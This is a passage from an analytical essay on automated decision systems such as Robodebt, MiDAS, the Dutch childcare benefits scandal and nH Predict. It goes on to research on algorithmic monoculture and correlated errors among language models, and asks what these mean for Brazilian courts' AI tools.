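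In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
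| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |

The difference is A$425 a fortnight, so the scheme would demand A$5,525 from a person who had reported every dollar correctly.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings but fails for casual workers, students with summer jobs and anyone who was out of work for part of the year. These are the people most likely to claim such a benefit. The errors were therefore heavily clustered in these groups, and anyone who knew the formula could have predicted that.

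The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That is an average of almost A$2,000 each. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

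People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2016, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a parliamentary answer by Shorten, then the minister responsible for government services. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made several such decisions in 2017.

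The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, or accepted Carney's reasoning and checked its other debts, but it did neither. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept using the method, The Canberra Times reports. A first-tier ruling settled only the case before the tribunal, so the department could give up one debt and keep collecting the rest.

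The department also avoided publicity by not appealing. First-tier rulings were not public, but an appeal would have made them so. People who received similar debt notices therefore had little chance of learning that others had already won with the same argument.

In the department's defence, a national agency can't change its policy whenever one tribunal member disagrees with it, since other members may take a different view. But an appeal is the normal way to settle such a disagreement. The defence also weakens as the losses accumulate, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says there were numerous first-tier decisions against averaging.

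The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read one of the key rulings. She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch of 400 people could not read them all. That is about 33 decisions per employee per year. The staff had other work, but the branch only needed someone to record why the department was losing and count how often the same reason came up.

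The scheme ended only after a public court case. In November 2019, more than two years after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. Victoria Legal Aid had brought the case for one client, Deanna Amato. A class action then led to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

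### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, handled unemployment insurance claims and looked for fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to work without human oversight.

Claimants later described MiDAS's rules in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. They alleged that it spread a worker's earnings over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year, and then treated any difference from the worker's weekly reports as a sign of fraud. They also alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and recorded fraud if no answer came within ten days. If this is right, the system treated a mismatch in the data as if it were an intention to deceive.

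Michigan could demand the benefits back along with a penalty of up to four times their value, so a false finding about $1,000 in benefits could cost a worker $5,000 before interest.

The state's first review of some of the cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. This led Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, to call for a review of all of them. The state agency reported on a larger review in August 2017, with these results:

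| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these figures imply about 44,000 false findings. Other counts are lower because they cover different cases. For example, Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) appeared before the larger review was complete.

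The error rate was much lower when a person took part in the decision, but more than four in ten of those findings were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to human checking.

Few of the people accused had a fair chance to appeal. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal usually won. The auditor had reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding.

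MiDAS is unusual because we can compare the results of appeals with a later review of many more findings. Appeals overturned about 92% of the findings they considered, and the later review reversed 85% of those made by software alone. The appeals were therefore a good guide to the overall error rate, although this may not be true of other systems.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued it. In 2017 it agreed to wider reforms and repaid about $21 million. A separate class action settled for $20 million in 2022.

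### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. Tens of thousands of them had to repay large sums, or were accused of fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. Two separate faults were involved, although people often blame the scandal on an algorithm. A model helped choose whom to investigate, and a legal rule determined how much a parent had to repay.

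The model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input was unlawful and discriminatory.

A high score led to a check, and didn't by itself take money from anyone. If the checks had been fair, an innocent parent with a high score would have lost some time and kept the benefit. The model mattered because it sent more foreign parents into a process that punished small mistakes very harshly. But the model didn't select everyone who suffered. For example, a well-known group of 235 families came to the tax authority's attention through an investigation of their childminding agency.

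Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Under the legal rule, called the *all-or-nothing* approach, those who could not prove that they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents should pay the remaining €1,200 but can prove only €1,000 of that. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they have to repay all €10,800. Under a proportional approach, the benefit is 90% of the €11,800 in proven costs, and they repay €180.

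Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, describes an equally extreme real case, in which the tax authority argued that a gap of €115 in 2013 justified taking away a whole year's benefit.

Appeals made the problem worse. The Netherlands' highest general administrative court, a division of the Raad van State (Council of State), followed the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 to October 2019, according to Advocatie. Lower courts normally follow its rulings, so a parent with an ordinary all-or-nothing case had little chance of winning in any court.

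The rulings also discouraged the government from correcting the rule. In late 2012, finance ministry officials discussed limiting how much parents had to repay. On 19 December the court ruled against a parent, and the ministry decided to follow that ruling and drop the idea, according to a later government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Officials considered a more lenient approach again in 2014 and 2015 but did not adopt one.

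The court had opportunities to change course. A legal working group set up for the court's own review identified rulings from April 2014 and June 2016 as moments to take stock of the approach (Raad van State, 2021). The court kept the approach for more than three years after the June 2016 ruling.

van Ettekoven, in *Tussen wet en recht*, explains the court's side as the president of the division. The statute was strict, people were abusing the benefit when the court first endorsed the approach, and the judges thought the law left them no room to weigh the consequences for each family. He accepts that the court stayed in its "strict groove" for too long.

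A parliamentary inquiry, whose report the Tweede Kamer published in December 2020, rejected the idea that the law had required such harsh treatment. It concluded that the administrative courts had contributed substantially to that treatment for years. The court later adopted a more lenient reading of the law before parliament had changed it, which supports the inquiry's view.

Some families won on narrower grounds before then. In one case, the court accepted that a family could not pay for childcare from September to December 2014 because the tax authority had suddenly stopped their benefit. Nextens reports that the national ombudsman, who in 2017 had criticised the authority's treatment of the 235 families, asked the government to use the ruling as a reason to help all of them. But the authority continued to fight other parents in court.

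On 23 October 2019, the court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in two rulings. It accepted a proportional calculation and required the tax authority to consider the effect on the family before demanding money back. The change affected hundreds of cases still before the courts, according to Nextens. Parents whose cases had already ended needed a separate remedy.

The government apologised in March 2020 in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020). It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each of them at least €30,000. In its own review, Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the court said it regretted changing course too late.

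### nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth sells such plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

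The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026).

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the tool override doctors and told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of its prediction. If so, the problem goes beyond automation bias, since employees would have followed the tool to keep their jobs even when they disagreed with it. According to Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and denied that it is used for coverage decisions.

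Many news stories repeat the lawsuit's most striking numbers as if they were facts. Their actual status is as follows:

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals reverse over 90% of denials | The plaintiffs' "information and belief" | UnitedHealth denies it |
| Only about 0.2% of patients appeal | A study of a different insurance market | UnitedHealth denies it |
| Denials of post-acute care more than doubled after 2019 | A US Senate investigation | A documented increase, but its cause is disputed |

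The 0.2% figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, mostly to people too young for Medicare. UnitedHealth Group argues in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the 90% figure seems to describe Medicare Advantage plans in general, including other companies' plans.

Better figures exist for the whole Medicare Advantage market. In 2023, its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. These figures cover all insurers and all kinds of care, so they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

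Appeal results also don't show how many denials were wrong. With a success rate of 80%, successful appeals make up 9.6% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was incorrect. In Michigan, the success rate of appeals was close to the overall error rate, but patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal a denial of care.

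The Senate finding needs similar caution. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites it as evidence that the rate of denials more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the same order accepts that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. Post-acute care includes both, so the tool may not have been involved in some of the additional denials.

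The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether the tool determines coverage. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the insurer's contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The court also let the plaintiffs sue without first completing the Medicare appeals process, because it had to assume at that stage that their allegations were true, and two of them would make appeals futile. The plaintiffs allege that patients who win an appeal soon receive another denial, and that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that reach the last stages, which prevents a final ruling. UnitedHealth denies both.

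In May 2026 the magistrate judge set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, and told the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). These dates may change, because on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The number of patients affected, if any, is therefore still unknown, and the case has produced no compensation.

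### Fixed rules and learned models

Robodebt used a fixed formula, and MiDAS, as the claimants describe it, also applied fixed rules. The Dutch all-or-nothing approach was a rule made by people. The Dutch risk model and nH Predict instead based their predictions on data about past cases.

The difference matters most for finding the error. With a formula, a lawyer can work out who is at risk without seeing any results. For example, a lawyer who understands averaging can see that people with uneven earnings will receive false debts. A learned model has no written rule to read, so investigators have to compare its outputs with correct answers and look for a pattern.

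A formula is also easier to challenge in court. A judge can declare averaging unlawful, and the ruling covers every debt calculated that way. With a learned model, a judge may be able to say only that one prediction was wrong. This may be why the UnitedHealth case has come to depend on who made the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by showing that the tool replaced physicians, and the company by showing that it didn't, regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

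For the same reason, the case may never reveal how accurate nH Predict is. In March 2026 Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design, purpose and use. But she did not require it to produce the underlying data, rules, source code or medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded they were relevant to the contract claims.

A fixed rule also makes past errors easier to correct. The Australian government could search for debts based on averaging and cancel them. If a learned model has misread one kind of case, someone has to define that kind and then find the cases without relying on the model that misread them.

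VICTOR's errors would probably be harder to detect than those of Robodebt and MiDAS, because VICTOR is a learned model. But as in the Dutch scandal, much of the harm from a wrong suggestion depends on the legal rules that apply afterwards.

### Did individual successes lead to correction of the whole class?

In the three cases where the facts are established, individual successes did not by themselves lead to correction for everyone else:

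| System | What happened after people won | What led to wider correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The department gave up those debts and kept the method | A public court case in 2019 |
| MiDAS | Single fraud findings fell, while others stood | Lawsuits, audits and a state review |
| Dutch benefits | Some families got their benefit back | The highest court's new reading in 2019 |
| nH Predict | New denials, according to the plaintiffs | Nothing so far |

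The wider corrections came when someone examined the method itself. In Australia, this required a case that the government could not end quietly by cancelling one debt. In Michigan, the auditor counted the results of many appeals together, and the successful appeals became evidence against the system.

Government bodies also treated their wins and losses differently. After the Dutch court ruled against one parent in 2012, the finance ministry applied the ruling to everyone. When Australian tribunals ruled in favour of individual welfare recipients, the department did not extend those rulings to other recipients. Both choices kept money coming in. A Brazilian court collects no money from a false match, but it does save work, so it may also have less reason to generalise from a successful challenge than from a failed one.

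Robodebt also suggests that the earlier appeal arithmetic overestimated the chance of a search by giving each successful appeal a separate 10% chance of starting one. The same department received all the tribunal rulings, and if it was willing to ignore the first ten, it would probably ignore the eleventh.

However, these cases are a selected sample. All of them became national scandals, which doesn't happen when a system's operators investigate the first successful appeal and fix the fault within a month. The sample therefore favors slow correction and can't show how often individual successful appeals lead to a wider repair. It also leaves out errors that nobody has discovered. The cases do show that a large public body can lose the same argument repeatedly and carry on for years.

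Amsterdam detected a problem earlier, while testing Smart Check, a learned model the city developed to select welfare applications for investigation. A 2025 joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the weight of the training examples to reduce the difference.

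The city then ran a pilot on real applications in 2023 and checked the results again. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that year, before the model went into regular use.

Amsterdam didn't have to wait for anyone to appeal, because it had planned to compare error rates between groups. But such a comparison can find only differences between groups that someone has defined. A similar test of VICTOR could compare appeals from different states or types of claimant and still miss the nurse's problem, unless someone had already defined appeals based on an enacted raise as a separate group.

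## Is the harm greater when many institutions use the same model?

Sharing a model can put the same error in every institution, even though it doesn't by itself increase the expected number of errors. Suppose 20 state courts use separate models, each with an independent 10% chance of misreading appeals like the nurse's. On average, two courts get these appeals wrong, and lawyers there can point to the other 18. If all 20 courts share one model with the same 10% risk, the average is still two, but either every court is wrong or none is.

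One advantage of the shared model is that it harms nobody 90% of the time, whereas with separate models at least one court is wrong 88% of the time. But when the shared model fails, it fails in every court, so no court's decisions would reveal the fault. Researchers call reliance on a single model *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants.

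### Two employers and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) contains the best-known theoretical result, a proof that two employers can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared ranking, yet make worse hires overall once both have switched.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, two of them equally good and one bad. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for every buyer. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The table shows how often each ranking puts the bad candidate in each position.

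| Ranking | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Algorithm | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The algorithm is more accurate, because it puts the bad candidate first less often and last more often. A firm's risk of hiring the bad candidate also depends on what the other firm does:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own recruiter | 26% | 29% |
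| Algorithm | 14.5% | 27.5% |

The algorithm lowers a firm's own risk whatever the other firm does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 27.5% risk, compared with 26% if both had kept their recruiters. With a shared ranking, the firm that chooses later gets the second candidate on the list, who is the bad one half the time. With separate recruiters, that firm gets a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, and its risk is 32%.

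Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that both firms value the candidates identically, that every candidate accepts an offer, and that the recruiters are independent and equally accurate. Their proof also needs two conditions:

- **The top name is worth having.** When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list.
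- **Weak competitors help.** The firm that chooses later does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from sharing it.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less. In another example with three firms, each firm's expected value was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm made no difference.

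Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos have since proved a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). If each firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the hires are worth at least half as much as they would be with the best possible choice of sources, however many firms there are. The proof requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate this condition without restriction, the loss has no limit. A model that consistently ranks one kind of good candidate too low violates the condition, so the result doesn't cover the clustered errors that matter most here.

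The hiring result doesn't carry over to courts, because it depends on firms competing for a limited number of good candidates. Any number of appeals can be assigned to the same theme, so courts that adopt a more accurate shared classifier will sort more appeals correctly on average. The question of who bears the remaining errors still applies to courts.

### When every system fails the same people

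Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it as:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

Suppose three companies consider the same ten excellent applicants, and each wrongly rejects two. If their errors were independent, all three would reject a given applicant 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all reject the same two people, the actual share is 20% and the measure is 25 (20% ÷ 0.8%). If they reject six different people, the measure is 0. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, but applicants end up without any offer only in the first.

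Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared data causes such failures by training small models on census and credit records. Some groups of models learned from the same records, and others from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model failed, although there were exceptions. The models' error rates were almost identical in both set-ups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

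Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. Image classifiers built on the same model, CLIP, failed together less than classifiers trained from scratch. This may be because CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern in commercial products. It used results from 2020 to 2022 on eleven datasets, each given to three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with the joint failure rate expected under independence calculated from the three systems' error rates.

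| Dataset and task | Error rate of the best system | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotions in faces | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| IMDB, sentiment of texts | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of texts | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to one system mostly corrected cases that another system already got right. Cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it did fix. When Amazon's system improved on WAIMAI, it corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but 78 other cases became ones that all three got wrong.

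These products are now outdated. People can also fail together. Toups and colleagues also compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous. But only the models showed a racial pattern. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin.

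### How much agreement is too much?

All of these comparisons use independent errors as the baseline. But two unrelated models can fail on the same cases just because those cases are harder than others.

Suppose two models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 appeals. If every appeal is equally difficult and the models' errors are independent, both models should misclassify the same 40 appeals on average. Now suppose 250 of the appeals are hard, with a 50% error rate, and 750 are easy, with a 10% error rate. Each model still makes 200 errors on average, but the expected number of shared errors rises to 70, even if the models' errors are independent within each group. An analyst who observes 70 shared errors would therefore find strong evidence of monoculture if they assumed equal difficulty, but none if they accounted for the difference in difficulty.

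Jo, Garg and Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper, tested how much this choice matters in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Earlier studies had found that language models share more errors than their accuracy alone would predict. Jo and colleagues reanalysed two of the datasets behind such findings. The HELM dataset covers 72 models answering 14,042 questions, and the other, from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, covers 451 models answering 11,994.

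They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form:

chance that a model answers a question correctly = Φ(*a* × *θ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers subtracted this predicted probability from the actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and checked whether the differences for two models were still correlated.

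The models looked strongly correlated before the analysis accounted for question difficulty. Accounting for it removed most of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty scores came from the same models. If a shared fault makes every model get a question wrong, the method counts the question as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this in a further experiment. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation almost vanished. As they added models from other companies, it reappeared among the OpenAI models, because the added models got some of the "hard" questions right.

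They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any agreement among models. Ten models can produce 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. If the analyst treats each pattern as its own type of question, the type determines which models answer correctly, so no agreement is left unexplained.

Jo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose a diverse set of models and questions, justify in advance what the baseline may explain away, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines. If the results conflict, researchers should look for the reason. Their own results did conflict, and they reached a different verdict on each dataset:

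- **HELM.** They could not tell. Overall ability and difficulty fit the data well, but the models may be too alike to reveal what they share.
- **Hugging Face.** They concluded that some monoculture exists. The models formed two clusters that matched who had built them and which family they came from, not which subjects they were good at.

The second verdict also depends on the judgment that a shared origin is part of the problem rather than a harmless explanation for agreement. That seems right if the purpose is to learn whether different developers would make different mistakes.

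The right baseline for a court depends on what it is trying to decide. It can count the litigants whom every model fails without considering how difficult their cases are. But to find out whether replacing a shared model with separate ones would help, it has to account for difficulty, preferably with a measure that doesn't come from the models. For example, several lawyers could sort the same appeals, and the court could treat the ones they disagree about as harder. Toups and colleagues had ten people's labels for each image in one dataset. The three systems failed together more often on images that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly everyone found clear.

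### Shutting a person out

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have made the main moral argument against shared models. Creel also worked on both studies of homogeneous outcomes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An arbitrary selection rule is one that serves the decision-maker's own aims poorly, such as hiring only people who wear purple shoelaces.
2. Employers and lenders have no general duty to others to pursue their own aims well. One employer's arbitrary rejection therefore wrongs nobody, unless it also discriminates illegally or breaks a promise.
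3. If many employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, they may all apply the same arbitrary rule.
4. A person whom the rule misjudges then loses access to much of an important part of life, such as work or credit.
5. Harm on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even help the employers.

They conclude that the wrong comes from many employers using the same rule, not from the rule being arbitrary. Even a rule that helps employers may not justify shutting someone out of a whole sector.

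When many employers use the same rule, some people can get several offers while others get none. The first offer usually matters far more than the third, so the distribution matters even if the total number of offers stays the same. This is a response to the objection that if there are ten jobs and twenty applicants, ten people will be disappointed whatever method employers use.

The argument fits precedent sorting less well. An employer may be free to prefer purple shoelaces, but a court has a duty to apply the law correctly. The false match therefore wrongs the nurse even if it happens only once, and premise 2 fails. The nurse also can't take the claim to another court the way an applicant can try another employer, so one court's mistake may shut the nurse out completely, whether or not courts in other states use the same model.

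A shared model can still hurt the nurse if it advises on successive stages of one case. If staff at the state court, at the STF and on the panel that hears an internal appeal all rely on it, the three decisions may all rest on a single reading of the argument.

Sharing a model between states mainly makes faults harder to discover. In the earlier example of five courts, the chance that at least one corrects the error falls from 67% to 20% if they all follow one model.

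### Why a lottery suits jobs better than judgments

Creel and Hellman propose making decisions less uniform. A vendor could train several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. An applicant whom one model misjudges would then have a chance with the next employer.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) extends the proposal to other scarce goods. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who distinguishes a *claim* from a *right*. Two patients who need the same kidney equally both have a claim to it, but only one can have it. A lottery at least gives both a fair chance. If one patient's claim is somewhat stronger, that patient should get better odds, but the other should still have some chance.

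The effect across many decisions can be large. Suppose the same two equally good applicants apply to ten firms, each with one interview slot. If all ten firms use a ranking that puts the same applicant first, the other gets no interviews. If each firm tosses a coin instead, a given applicant has about a one in a thousand chance of getting none.

A right works differently because, according to Broome, it directly determines what someone must do, without any comparison between people. If the nurse is legally entitled to a raise, another nurse's success doesn't reduce that entitlement, and the court can recognise both. A lottery among models would give some nurses the correct answer and others the wrong one on identical facts. The court would make about as many errors and bring back the inconsistency that the 2004 reform was meant to remove.

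Jain and colleagues also argue that a fixed ranking makes uncertain predictions look more certain than they are. The same can happen in courts, for example when an appeal scores 0.51 and the cut-off is 0.5. But a court can have someone read the appeal properly, whereas a hospital with one kidney can't resolve its shortage by deliberating longer.

### What Brazilian courts share

Brazilian courts use a platform called Sinapses to store, train, distribute and audit AI models, and one of its aims is to make sharing them easier. Rondônia's state court developed Sinapses, and the CNJ made it the national platform in 2020 (Salomão, Tauk et al., 2023, *Inteligência Artificial*).

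In September 2022 the platform listed 38 projects, 21 of them from Rondônia's court. A tool can be listed even if other courts don't use it. For example, JANUS, which Bahia's electoral court built, appeared four times. It was in use in Bahia and almost finished in Piauí, but the electoral courts of Rio de Janeiro and Pernambuco had not started work on it.

At that time, VICTOR was not on the platform and the STF did not share it with other courts, so they were not running the same model. Its errors could still reach them through the appeals the STF returned.

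The STJ put its tool Athos on Sinapses. Athos represents each document as a list of 300 numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. It uses these lists to group appeals and identify repetitive themes. According to the STJ, six employees using Athos now do screening work that once took 32.

The court also used Athos to convert about 3.8 million judgments into lists of numbers for a separate tool that identifies the subject of new cases. If Athos gives two legally different kinds of appeal nearly the same numbers, both tools may confuse them. A shared model can therefore cause related errors within a single court, even if no other court uses it.

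Courts can also share data while building separate models. Codex, another national system from Rondônia and the CNJ, collects case records that courts can use for training. Cohen and colleagues show how shared training data can make separate models fail together. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing on enacted-raise appeals because its training data happen to contain too few of them. If three courts train on independent samples, the chance that all three models fail is 0.8%. If they train on the same sample, the chance can be as high as 20%, even if each court writes its own software.

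The 2022 list contains little about commercial language models, which spread through the courts later. The survey of judges and court staff that Miranda cites doesn't show how many of them used the same product. If many did, their courts could share a model without having agreed to. They might still make different errors, because the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the overlap in errors depends a lot on how each user adapts the model. Two courts that give the same model different instructions and different parts of the file may get different answers about the nurse's appeal.

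## Would a second model catch what the first one missed?

A second model exposes a mistake only if it gives a different answer. Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a second model of similar quality would disagree with only about 40% of the first one's errors.

### Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time

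Suppose a court runs two classifiers on every appeal, and a person reads each appeal on which they disagree. Each model is wrong on 10% of appeals. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share is:

both wrong = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

At ρ = 0.5 this is 5.5%, so over half of the first model's errors also defeat the second. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

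both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√[*p*₁(1−*p*₁)·*p*₂(1−*p*₂)]

The table shows the result for 10,000 appeals if the only question is whether one theme applies. Each model makes 1,000 errors, and when both are wrong about the same appeal, they always give the same answer.

| ρ | Both models wrong | First model's errors exposed | Appeals a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.3 | 370 | 630 | 1,260 |
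| 0.5 | 550 | 450 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 820 | 180 | 360 |

Half of the appeals in the last column are ones that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is one drawback of adding a second model.

The number of errors the two models share depends on the second model's accuracy as well as on ρ, the correlation between their errors. A second model that errs on 5% of appeals, with ρ = 0.5, shares about as many errors with the first as one that errs on 10%, with ρ = 0.3. A court that chose the second model with the lowest correlation could therefore choose the wrong one.

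With many themes to choose from, two models that are both wrong may also choose different themes, and their disagreement would flag the appeal. If they choose the same wrong theme 60% of the time, 330 of the 550 shared errors at ρ = 0.5 go undetected and 220 are flagged. Disagreement is least likely when one wrong theme is much more plausible than the others. For example, two models that misread the nurse's appeal would probably both put it under public pay. When both models miss a match, they always agree, because both suggest no theme.

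### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for more than 350 language models. Two of their three datasets consist of multiple-choice questions with known answers:

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
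| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while those in HELM have four. Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 CVs fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. They are less clearly errors, since people can reasonably disagree about a CV.

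The random figures assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, so some of the excess agreement may come from trick questions. This is Jo and colleagues' baseline objection. But a court that wants to know whether a second model would flag a mistake needs the observed figure, whatever causes the agreement.

Kim and colleagues also tested which features of two models predict agreement on wrong answers:

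- **Developer.** Sharing one added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM. The effect in the CV data was not statistically significant.
- **Architecture.** Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only dataset for which this information was consistently available.
- **Accuracy.** Their estimates imply that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on HELM.

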